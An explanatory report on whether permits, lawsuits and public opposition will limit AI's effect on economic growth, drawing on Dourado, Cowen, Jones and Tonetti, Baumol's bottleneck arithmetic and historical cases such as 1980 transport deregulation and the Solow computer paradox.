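# How far regulation, lawsuits and public opposition limit the economic effects of AI

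## The claim that law and politics will hold back the economic effects of AI

Some economists accept that artificial intelligence (AI) will keep improving quickly but doubt that it will make rich countries far richer within a decade or two, as many of the people who build it expect. They argue that firms in much of a modern economy need official permission for what they do. A firm cannot put up an apartment block, string a power line or sell a new drug until a public body agrees, and neighbours, rivals or campaigners can often challenge that decision in court. If the need for permission is what limits output in these industries, better technology will add little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a version of this argument on Twitter in 2021, and the economist Eli Dourado developed it industry by industry in January 2023.

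### Output, productivity and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Dividing it by the population gives output per person, a rough guide to material living standards. GDP can rise because people work longer hours or businesses install more machines, so economists also track total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when the same people and equipment produce more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reports in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) that output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025, while the combined inputs of labour and capital grew 1.7%. Total factor productivity grew by the difference, 0.8% after rounding.

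A new technology can raise output once, or it can make output grow faster year after year, and people often confuse the two. Suppose AI made all software free. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist that discusses an article by the economist Charles Jones. The labour and money that now go into software would move to other uses, and output would rise by roughly 2%, which is one ordinary year's growth. The economy would then be larger, but it would grow at its old pace unless more gains of this kind kept coming.

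History gives some reason for caution about predictions that AI will speed up economic growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them visibly changed the long-run rate.

Economic transformation here means growth in output per person of at least 4% a year, twice the usual rate, for a decade or more. Over ten years, people become 22% richer at 2% growth and 48% richer at 4%, so AI would have to leave them about a fifth better off than they would have been without it. Explosive growth means growth at about ten times the rate of the past century, also for at least a decade.

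Forecasts fall on both sides of the 4% line. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Coyle, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published scenarios in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. (Growth per person would be a little lower wherever the population is rising.) The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They call even that "massive", and growth of 4.7% a year would be enough to double the economy in 15 years.

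### Dourado's tour of the economy

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Dourado notes that computers and smartphones changed how people work, yet US total factor productivity grew well only between 1995 and 2005. The economist Robert Solow had already remarked in 1987 that computers were spreading without a matching rise in productivity. Dourado suspects that AI could go the same way. To check, he asks what limits each of several large industries, since only large ones can move the national total.

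He argues that land-use policy, the local rules on what owners may build and where, is the main driver of housing costs in big cities. Those rules come from local politics, which depends on personal relationships and beating the other side, and he sees no way for software to change them. He once expected the internet to break estate agents' hold on home sales, but in 2023 they still took nearly 6% of the sale price of most American homes. He also doubts that robots will make construction much cheaper.

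Dourado's energy example fits the claim best. Anyone who wants to build a wind farm, a nuclear plant, a gas pipeline, a transmission line or a mine faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. He grants that digital tools have improved drilling and turbine design and that AI may find new battery materials, but these advances don't get projects approved.

He has several complaints about transport. When he wrote, the Biden administration opposed cutting even one person from cargo train crews, and supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for fifty years. He also cites the country's failure to build high-speed rail, the unusually high cost of subways in English-speaking countries, and the Jones Act, a 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships.

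Dourado thinks the largest possible gain in health care would come from cheaper drugs, because a few pills can sometimes replace an operation by highly trained specialists. The obstacle is clinical trials, whose cost per patient has risen from $10,000 to $500,000, according to figures he cites from the health news site STAT.

Media is the only industry he is sure AI will disrupt, because it requires no environmental impact statements and the First Amendment lets anyone enter. But media makes up perhaps 2% of world GDP, and people already have more to watch and read than they can use. He concludes that unless people do the slow work of changing national and local politics, "no matter how good AI models get, the Great Stagnation will continue". The Great Stagnation is a common name for the weak productivity growth of recent decades.

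Dourado admits he could be wrong. As a teenager he tried online video over a dial-up modem, got about one frame a second, and decided it would never work. He still thinks he would have been right to predict that online video would add little to economic growth.

The essay is persuasive about where to look for barriers but much weaker on how much they matter. It covers four industries and the media, and it does not estimate how much output any barrier prevents. It also mixes different kinds of obstacles. A zoning rule is a legal and political barrier, which a legislature made and could repeal. But Dourado blames most of the rise in trial costs on dysfunction within the industry, and his doubts about construction robots are about their expense. Legislatures cannot simply repeal problems like these, so political reform would achieve less if these problems explain more of the slowness.

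### Cowen's bottlenecks

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar view through a more general argument. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argues that when work has several steps, speeding up one step shifts the hold-up to another. His example is drug development. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the limit would be how fast the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, approves them. If the FDA could handle only fifty new drugs a year (an invented number), patients would get fifty whether companies had fifty good candidates or five hundred. Those fifty might be better drugs, since companies could pick the most promising candidates, but the gain would be much less than tenfold.

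This argument gets stronger as AI improves. As machine intelligence becomes more abundant, it is less likely to be the scarce input, and the next improvement adds less unless other constraints also loosen.

Cowen says that many of the human bottlenecks to AI's economic effects are regulatory, but that others are not, such as slow adopters, employees who hate AI, and energy shortages. In remarks to *The Economist*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he also mentioned human stupidity, limits on data and sluggish institutions. One could therefore accept everything he says about bottlenecks and still think that law and politics play a minor part.

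Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, though he calls this "very much a guess". New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a May 2026 keynote in which he still used that figure, with growth rising from roughly 2% to 2.5%. Over ten years, that would leave people 28% richer instead of 22%, which is well short of a transformation. He stresses that none of this rests on pessimism about the models.

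### How a barrier raises the cost of a project

The simplest barrier is a ban. The economic loss it causes is hard to see because no statistic measures the value of the activity it prevents, such as supersonic flights.

A permit requirement mostly delays a project, and the delay lowers the investors' return. In a hypothetical project, a developer buys a site for $20 million, spends $80 million on construction a year later, and sells the finished building for $130 million two years after that. The return is 12.6% a year. If the permit takes two years longer and every price stays the same, the developer builds three years after buying the land and sells after five, and the return drops to 10.3%. Investors who can earn 12% elsewhere at similar risk will fund the first project and turn down the second. A developer who needs a 12% return can pay up to $21.1 million for the site with the quick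 permit, but only $16.8 million with the slow one.

Some landowners in Los Angeles obtain permits first and then sell the land ready to build on. Soltas and Gruber (2026), in *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, followed plots that came up for sale both with and without approval and found that developers pay 50% more for approved vacant land. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the time saved would alone justify a premium of 27% to 45%, depending on the statistical controls. They attribute the rest to the effort of getting through the process. But some of the premium may not be a cost of permitting, because approval may also reassure buyers about hidden problems such as contaminated soil. They estimate that this could explain up to 40% of the premium.

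A lawsuit adds risk, which can lead a developer to abandon a project even if the suit causes no delay and is unlikely to succeed. Suppose the developer in the invented example gets the quick permit but faces a one-in-ten chance that a court will cancel it before construction starts, leaving the site worthless. At a required return of 12%, the project's expected value in today's money falls from a gain of $1.1 million to a loss of $1.0 million. The suit could also lead lenders and other investors to ask for 13% instead of 12%, which alone would turn the $1.1 million gain into a loss of $0.7 million.

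Public opposition has no legal force of its own and works through the other three: opponents elect officials who pass bans, attend the hearings that delay permits, and pay for lawsuits. In Los Angeles, according to Soltas and Gruber, political appointees hear appeals against planning decisions in public. About three in four developments of five or more homes also go through some form of review under California's environmental law, and one in five of those reviews is appealed. Surveys of the state's planners suggest that developers often abandon projects at these stages, so counting only completed buildings and their delays understates the effect on construction.

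Savings from AI can make up for a delay, but they can't help a project that the law forbids. If AI cut the building cost of the delayed project by a tenth, to $72 million, the developer would clear 12% again despite the two lost years. Delay also does the most harm to projects that were barely worth building. A very profitable project still goes ahead, but later and with a smaller return.

### What AI can do in December 2026

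In work done with symbols, such as mathematics and programming, it is now hard to argue that AI is too weak to have large economic effects. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI also writes most of the code at the major AI companies. Four years earlier, models could barely write a coherent line of code. Dourado doubted in 2023 that a language model could ever produce work far above the average. He has since been proved wrong about that, but his argument about permits does not depend on it.

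Little of this is visible in American productivity figures yet. Output per hour has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, against about 1.3% from 2013 to 2019, and optimists credit technology. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, disagrees. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he attributes most of the rise to firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. Total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their staff and machines, grew by just 0.07% in the year to March 2026. One would expect this if Dourado is right, but also if firms simply need more time to learn to use AI. The figures also end before the autumn's mathematical results.

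### Questions for a judge of the claim

Anyone who wants to know how much of AI's progress will reach economic output, and when, has to answer the following, roughly in this order:

1. How far can a few slow industries hold down growth in the whole economy when everything else improves quickly?
2. When an industry is slow, how much of that comes from law and politics, and how much from other causes?
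3. How much output do legal and political barriers cost in housing, energy, transport and health care, and what happened where governments lowered them?
4. Can regulation, lawsuits and public hostility slow AI itself, for example by blocking data centres?
5. Did resistance to earlier technologies stop them, or only delay them?
6. Will AI do more to help applicants through the barriers or to help opponents raise them?
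7. Given all this, how likely is economic transformation, and by what date?

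## How much a slow sector can hold back the whole economy

A slow sector can hold back the economy if it is large, or if people can't easily do without what it produces. Size is easier to measure. The table covers the four industries Dourado examined besides media.

| Sector | Industries counted | Share of US GDP, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and construction | Real estate | about 12% |
| | Construction | about 4.5% |
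| Energy | Mining, including oil and gas | 1.5% |
| | Utilities | about 1.5% |
| Transport | Transport and warehousing | about 3.5% |
| Health | Health care and social assistance | about 7.5% |
| All four | | about 30% |

The mining figure comes from *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024), a table from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the GDP statistics. The other figures are approximate and could be off by as much as a percentage point. Real estate is so large because GDP includes the rent homeowners would pay if they were tenants in their own homes. The row also covers offices and shops.

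The table shows shares of value added, which is what an industry contributes after paying its suppliers. FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, defines it as employees' pay plus operating surplus, plus taxes on production and imports less subsidies. Shares of spending can be very different. Americans spend roughly 18% of GDP on health care, more than twice the figure in the table. Part of a hospital bill goes to drug manufacturers and cleaning contractors, and statisticians count that money under manufacturing and business services. They also count public hospitals under government. Household energy bills understate what people spend on energy, because people also pay for it in the price of bread, steel and air travel.

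The formula below uses spending shares. Counting health care at 18% of GDP would bring the four sectors to about 40%, with some double counting. But parts of these industries improve quickly and face few legal barriers. The worked example makes the harsh assumption that 35% of the economy does not improve at all for ten years.

### The arithmetic

In an economy with a slow sector and a fast sector, the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how readily buyers switch between the two. If slow goods become 1% more expensive relative to fast goods, buyers reduce the quantity of slow goods they buy, relative to fast goods, by σ%. When σ is one, this reduction offsets the higher price, and each sector keeps its share of spending. When σ is below one, the quantity falls by less than the price rises, so a larger share of spending goes to whatever is scarce. Housing is an example, since few people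 whose rent doubles move to a flat half the size.

Let s be the slow part's share of spending at the start. Let S and F be the output of the slow and fast parts, as multiples of their starting levels. From the definition of σ, the price of slow goods relative to fast goods changes by a factor of (F/S)^(1/σ). Multiplying that by the change in relative quantities, S/F, gives the change in relative spending, which is (S/F)^k, where k = (σ − 1)/σ. The slow part's share of spending is then:

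s·S^k ÷ [s·S^k + (1 − s)·F^k]

Growth in total output at any moment is the average of the two parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. Adding up that growth over time gives total output, Y, as a multiple of where it started:

Y = [s·S^k + (1 − s)·F^k]^(1/k)

At an elasticity of exactly one, k is zero and the formula becomes S^s × F^(1 − s).

If the slow 35% doesn't grow while the rest grows tenfold in ten years, or about 26% a year, total output rises to 2.4 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5. At that elasticity k is −1, so the multiple is 1 ÷ (0.35 + 0.65/10).

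| Elasticity | Total output after ten years | Average growth per year | Frozen part's final share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 times | 16% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 times | 9% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 1.3 times | 2.7% | over 99% |

Growth slows over the ten years, which the averages don't show. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output grows by 15% in the first year and by 4% in the tenth. With an elasticity of 0.2, most of the gain comes in the first three years, and the economy barely grows after that. Making the fast part's output infinite instead of tenfold would raise total output to only 2.9 times its starting level at 0.5, and would make almost no difference at 0.2.

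With 35% of the economy frozen, total growth stays below 4% a year, the threshold for economic transformation, only if the elasticity is under about 0.27. This result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. At an elasticity of 0.2, total growth is 2.7%, but it rises to 4.7% if the slow part grows at an ordinary 2% a year, and to about 6% if only 10% of the economy is frozen. Slow sectors alone can therefore prevent a transformation only if they are large, barely growing and very hard to replace. Tenfold growth everywhere else is also a bold assumption, and if the other sectors grew less, the slow ones could prevent a transformation under less extreme conditions.

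### The Baumol effect

The last column of the table shows the Baumol effect, named after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. His best-known example was the string quartet, which needs as many musicians as ever while other work gets more productive. In the example at 0.5, the frozen part's output stays the same, but its share of spending rises from 35% to 84% because its price rises a hundredfold relative to everything else. As that share grows, further progress in the fast part adds less and less to total growth.

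Coey (2025) warns in a blog post against reading too much into this. If code becomes almost free, its weight in GDP falls toward zero and measured growth stalls, but people still have all that code, so near-zero growth in such an economy would be nothing like a recession. Coey is right about the growth rate at the end of the process, but the total gain is still small when the elasticity is low. Coey concedes in a footnote that cumulative growth still tracks living standards if people divide their spending in the same way at every income. The formula makes that assumption, and with an elasticity of 0.2 it implies that people end up only 30% better off after a tenfold improvement in most of what they buy.

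### What economists know about the elasticity

Both sides of this debate rely on estimates of substitution between capital and labour, not between sectors such as housing and software, so the estimates give only indirect support to any row of the table. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 for the elasticity between the tasks that make up production. They cite a review by Gechert and colleagues that puts the average capital–labour figure at 0.3, and more recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms also hand new tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a different review and apply it directly to tasks.

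Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to owners of computing equipment rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would be spending an ever larger share of their costs on it. This is good evidence that the elasticity is below one, but weak evidence of how far below.

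The prices implied by the formula give reason to doubt that the bottom row would hold for a whole decade. Suppose a month's rent costs as much as two laptops today. After ten years it would cost as much as 200 laptops at an elasticity of 0.5, and 200,000 at 0.2. Long before that, people would move to places that allow building, crowd together, or vote for different rules. Coey adds that inventors would look for substitutes. Recordings became one for the string quartet, and Baumol himself later called them close substitutes for live performance. An elasticity that is low for small price changes could therefore be much higher for large ones.

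### Automation since 1950

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti build a full growth model on the same formula. In their model, every product requires a fixed set of tasks, so the tasks that improve slowly limit output. A firm does each task with either workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. It switches a task to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving quickly and workers do not.

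To measure this, they combined official figures on output, capital and labour with estimates of the share of tasks machines had taken over by each decade. The estimates came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far firms had automated them. By this estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over that time, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

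Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had not automated any more tasks after 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving. Total factor productivity actually grew 1.2% a year. It would have grown about 1 percentage point a year less, and at least 87% of the growth would have disappeared. This is the Baumol effect again. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that their share of costs fell to almost nothing, so further improvements in them would barely have mattered.

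Laws that reserve work for people, such as a minimum crew on freight trains, freeze automation in one job, as the thought experiment does across the whole economy. No government has frozen automation everywhere for seventy years. Freezing it in a single industry from 1987 would have reduced growth less, removing about half of productivity growth in retail or software and a fifth in computer manufacturing.

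The 87% estimate of lost growth is sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum estimate of the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. They call this part of the measurement "heroic".

### Two simulations of the future

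To project future growth with the same model, Jones and Tonetti add research, which also consists of tasks that machines can take over. More automation produces more ideas, which improve the machines and let them take over more tasks. On its own, this loop would speed up growth, but the tasks that people still do slow it down.

In one simulation, machines keep improving faster than people by the historical margin, and growth rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant 2%. The other simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as computers have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060, though in reality something would run out first. This second simulation starts with growth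 of 4.2% a year, about double the usual American rate, so its dates are early for any world where the statistics don't yet show faster growth.

Neither simulation includes legal barriers, so firms automate a task as soon as it is profitable. The closest equivalent is a variant in which machines can never do 3% of the tasks, whatever the reason. This makes no visible difference for 75 years at the historical pace of automation, but it prevents the explosion at the computer-industry pace. A small set of tasks that the law reserves for people could therefore have little economic effect for decades and become a major constraint only once AI has transformed almost everything else.

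Jones and Tonetti's paper is still a draft, and its results have changed considerably. In February 2026 they attributed "around half" of past growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave. An earlier draft put output in 2060 at 19% above trend, while the March version puts incomes 13% above trend. Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show growth reaching 13% in the fast simulation. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post about a later talk, dates that figure to 2040 and gives the newer elasticity as 0.2. A lower elasticity alone would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other settings too.

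### Where the freed workers go

The 35% example assumes that nothing moves from the fast part to the slow part. Jones and Tonetti make the same assumption in a simpler calculation and find that GDP would rise by only 18% if AI did half of all paid work, about a third of the economy, at no cost. Jones's summer 2026 article, which Conversable Economist summarises, has a similar case in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives the same 19% at an elasticity of 0.2 if the people and equipment that AI replaces do nothing else.

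Erdil and Besiroglu assume they do. In their version, the economy has a fixed stock of inputs spread evenly over all tasks. AI then makes every task except a fraction f essentially free, and all the inputs move to the remaining tasks. Output rises by a factor of f^((1 − k)/k), where k is defined as before. With 90% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, f is 0.1 and k is −1, so output rises a hundredfold.

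That hundredfold gain is the product of two tenfold gains. One comes from the free output of the automated tasks, which the economy would get even if no one changed jobs. The other comes from the move to the remaining tasks, each of which now has ten times the inputs. The gain from moving is always 1/f, whatever the elasticity. Coey's 2025 post illustrates this with the most extreme case, in which people want exactly one house for every unit of code and accept no substitute. Half the workers start in each trade. When coding becomes effortless, the coders become builders and the economy produces twice as many houses.

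A legal barrier can stop workers freed by AI from raising output in a slow sector. If a city allows only a thousand new flats a year, a programmer who retrains as a carpenter doesn't add to that number. A nursing home that is short of staff can use the same person, perhaps after a course and a licence. Both industries look equally slow, but only the nursing home will improve when AI frees workers elsewhere. In the 35% example, with an elasticity of 0.2 and everything else free to produce, output rises to 1.3 times its original level if inputs stay put and 3.7 times if they can all move. Over ten years, that is growth of 2.7% or 14% a year.

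Full mobility is unrealistic even without legal barriers, because programmers can't retrain as nurses in a month and data centres can't do the work of cranes. Erdil and Besiroglu list other weaknesses. If AI could supply only nine times the existing effort on each task, even complete automation would raise output just tenfold. They also have no good estimate of f and see no strong reason for it to be below 25%. A large gain spread over many decades would not produce explosive growth either. They still think regulation of AI is unlikely to block such growth, but their argument mostly concerns rules on AI itself, not older rules on building or medicine.

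### Disputes about the model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks at once, but companies would surely aim research at the bottlenecks, where profits would be largest. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in chips, and has no way for AI to speed up AI research. It bases its research productivity on decades when scientists had no AI. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

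The objection that research can remove bottlenecks is strong where the bottleneck is technical. If robots can't rewire a house, a company that solves the problem will make a fortune. Research does less against a permit requirement. It can sometimes find a way around one, such as a pill that replaces an operation, but the pill also needs approval.

Bayesian Investor goes further than Coey and expects robots to match human workers around the end of this decade. In that view, Jones's weak links would then disappear, because they are human tasks, and growth could reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once labour is no longer the scarce input. That doesn't follow, because the formula applies to any scarce input, and Bayesian Investor also expects other limits, such as energy, to remain after 2030. A shortage of building permits, for example,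 would still slow a fully robotic economy.

The economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated much of this in *The Great Inflection* in 2023. They asked whether explosive growth would follow if AI could do most or all of what people do. Clancy put the chance at 10–20%, and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

Clancy argues from history that AI will change the growth rate only if automation becomes much faster or complete. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and the displaced researchers retrain for the remaining tasks. If new discoveries also get 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays constant. This fits the steady growth of the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators.

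Besiroglu argues that AI differs from earlier machines, which each did one narrow job and forced firms to reorganise around them. A single AI system can learn many jobs, and more computing power makes it better at all of them. Besiroglu reckoned that if AI did 75% of tasks, it might take ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling all human effort, but that chips make this feasible. On this view, a sceptic has to show that about a quarter of all tasks will remain beyond AI for a very long time.

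Clancy answered that "a billion little bottlenecks" might together stop explosive growth, though he did not think any one of them would. Crops need time to grow, robots may work less well than hoped, and people like human performers. Many of his examples are legal: American carmakers generally have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, new drugs need trials, and plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. Progress since 2023 has supported Besiroglu's view of how quickly AI would learn cognitive work, but it has provided little evidence about whether these bottlenecks would limit growth.

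Besiroglu proposed a useful standard for claims about bottlenecks, with raw materials in mind. The scarce thing must be vital and very hard to replace even with advanced technology, and a determined effort must be unable to raise its supply about tenfold. Housing in expensive cities is vital and hard to replace, but builders could add far more of it if the rules changed, so it meets the standard only as long as voters keep the rules. It therefore matters how much of the slowness in these industries comes from rules.

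## Telling legal and political barriers from other causes of slow growth

An industry's productivity can grow slowly for reasons that changing the law would not remove, and productivity figures alone don't distinguish these from legal barriers. A nurse can only wash and turn so many patients in an hour. A roofing firm with five employees won't buy a robot that would stand idle most of the week. Where demand is weak, as for newsprint, companies have little reason to invest in better methods. Statisticians can also miss improvements, such as an artificial hip that costs the same as before but lasts twice as long. Even a legal, cheap and useful technology can take decades to spread.

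### Four tests

One way to isolate the effect of law is to compare the same technology under different rules. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled air fares between American states, but not the fares of airlines that stayed within one state. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew ordinary jets between Los Angeles and San Francisco for about half of what the regulated airlines charged for similar distances in the east. Because the aircraft were the same, the rules became the main suspected cause. The regulated airlines replied that California had better weather and busier routes. Such comparisons mislead when places differ in more than their rules, as they usually do.

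Another test is to compare output before and after a rule change. In 2001 British Columbia adopted a regulatory budget, which limits the total number of rules. Coffey and McLaughlin (2022), in *Regulation and Economic Growth*, estimate that the province's growth rate then rose by about 25% relative to other Canadian provinces, which would turn 2% growth into 2.5%. But the new government also cut income tax by about a quarter that year, and the province was coming out of a decade of poor growth. Governments often change rules when the economy is doing badly, so some of the improvement would have come anyway.

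Emergencies help separate the effect of rules from other causes because a government can suspend rules overnight, before slower influences have time to change. Early in the pandemic, Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, began to pay for video appointments that it had mostly refused to cover. Its patients had fewer than a million remote appointments in 2019 and more than 50 million in 2020. Dourado cites telemedicine as proof that medicine changes slowly, since it took a pandemic to get even this modest service. The technology was years old, so payment rules had clearly held it back. But patients also suddenly wanted to avoid waiting rooms, and use fell from its peak when clinics reopened, even though Medicare kept paying. Emergencies bring unusual demand, money and public patience, and a test that ignores these will overstate the effect of the rules.

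The last test breaks down a project's time into design, permits, lawsuits, finance and construction. If a power line takes ten years, including four for permits, faster permits can save at most four years. They may save less, because a developer waiting for a permit is often also waiting for a loan or a customer. The breakdown can also understate the harm from legal and political barriers, because it leaves out abandoned projects and counts as design any time spent redesigning a building to satisfy objectors.

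### Airlines, trucking and railways around 1980

The clearest American before-and-after case is the deregulation of airlines in 1978 and of trucking and railways in 1980. Congress removed most federal control over prices, routes and the entry of new firms, but kept safety rules.

Trucking companies once needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission for the routes they served and the goods they carried, and established carriers could object to newcomers. Companies sold these certificates, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Once the commission granted certificates freely, they became almost worthless, and the number of licensed carriers more than doubled within ten years. The price of a certificate had measured what the barrier was worth to the companies it protected, much as the premium on approved land did in Soltas and Gruber's study of Los Angeles.

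Railways became free to set most of their own prices and could close unprofitable lines more easily. By 1990 the large railways carried about a tenth more freight than in 1980 with less than half the workers. About half of airline seats were empty in the early 1970s, compared with fewer than one in five today.

Deregulation explains only part of these improvements. Inflation-adjusted air fares had already been falling for decades because jets were cheaper to run than propeller aircraft. Fuel prices jumped in 1979 and pushed every carrier to economise. Railways also gained from long hauls of Wyoming coal, and some of the fall in trucking prices came from lower wages for drivers rather than higher productivity. Still, three industries with very different technology improved after the same kind of legal change, and only the law can explain why trucking certificates were worth so much.

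Even a large productivity gain in one industry can be hard to see in national figures. If an industry that makes up 3% of the economy becomes 50% more productive over ten years, it adds only about 0.12 percentage points a year to national growth. A gain of that size would not have stood out in the period when total factor productivity growth slowed from about 0.35% a year (1972 to 1988) to 0.11% (1988 to 1996), according to BLS estimates quoted in David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

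The public also lost unusually little when Congress abolished the transport rules, because most of them protected existing companies from competition. Planning rules and drug trials protect neighbours and patients as well, so repealing them would expose people to harm that the transport reforms mostly avoided.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

Computers are Dourado's main historical evidence. He argues that productivity stagnated despite them because they did nothing to ease the biggest bottlenecks in housing, energy, transport and health. Economists have tried to explain the same puzzle since Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987. David puts American total factor productivity growth, adjusted for the quality of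 labour and equipment, at about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966 and 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s and slowed again after 2005. *The U.S. productivity slowdown* (Sprague, 2021) examines which industries were behind the change. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from that analysis to show how much some of the most important industries added to or subtracted from annual growth in total factor productivity.

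| Industry | 1997–2005 (percentage points) | 2005–2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Retail trade | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Wholesale trade | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Banks and other lenders | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| Securities and investments | 0.07 | −0.04 |
| Utilities | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| Real estate | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Oil and gas extraction | −0.03 | 0.12 |

Computer manufacturing and wholesale and retail trade together added 0.85 percentage points a year to growth during the surge, but only 0.08 points afterwards. Over the same periods, the combined contribution of utilities, real estate, and oil and gas rose from −0.11 to 0.28 points. If barriers in the physical industries had caused the slowdown, that contribution should have fallen.

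The figures are more consistent with a weaker version of Dourado's argument, that barriers may have kept the surge smaller than it could have been. Energy and property contributed nothing to productivity growth in the best decade for computers so far. But it isn't clear from the table whether permits were the reason or whether computers are just of little use to landlords and power stations.

Dourado suspects that the opening of China, not digital technology, produced the surge. The timing fits this idea poorly, because China joined the World Trade Organization only in December 2001 and trade with it kept growing after 2005. In *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014), the economist John Fernald found that the slowdown began before the recession and was concentrated in industries that produce information technology or use it intensively. He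 used state and industry data to rule out the housing and finance bubbles as its cause. Fernald concludes that productivity growth had returned to about its 1973–1995 pace after an exceptional decade.

The four tests mostly suggest that the law does not explain the rises and falls in productivity growth. Growth has been slow in all the major rich economies since the mid-2000s, although their rules on land, energy and medicine differ a great deal. In the United States, those rules did not loosen sharply in 1995, when growth sped up, or tighten sharply in 2005, when it slowed. The pandemic showed that payment rules had held back telemedicine, but that is one service in one industry. Offices didn't need a permit to buy personal computers, so something else must explain the delay before computers raised productivity.

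### Why the gains from computers were late and short

David argues that businesses need decades to reorganise around a technology with many uses. The first central power stations for electric light opened in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors provided less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share rose from about 5% in 1899 to 11% in 1904 and passed 50% only in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let managers arrange the factory floor to suit the work. David found that the switch to separate motors was closely associated with the surge in factory productivity between 1919 and 1929.

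The law was not the main cause of that delay, and one set of laws may have shortened it. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* notes that new limits on immigration made American workers more expensive, which gave owners a stronger reason to get more out of each worker.

David estimates that computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electrification had through its factories by around 1900. Offices were also using computers badly. Personal computers replaced systems built for one job, such as dedicated word processors, and made documents look better without changing how teams worked. Writing a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and printer support, which David thinks could raise the cost of a letter.

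In 2000, David thought a strong revival of productivity was possible, and one was already under way. Adoption lag therefore explains the long wait and the surge well, but it explains the slowdown after 2005 less well, because firms should still have been learning. The theory is also hard to disprove unless its supporters say when the gains should arrive, since they can always answer that the real gains are yet to come. It partly overlaps with the legal explanation, because David counts new regulatory frameworks among the changes a new technology may need.

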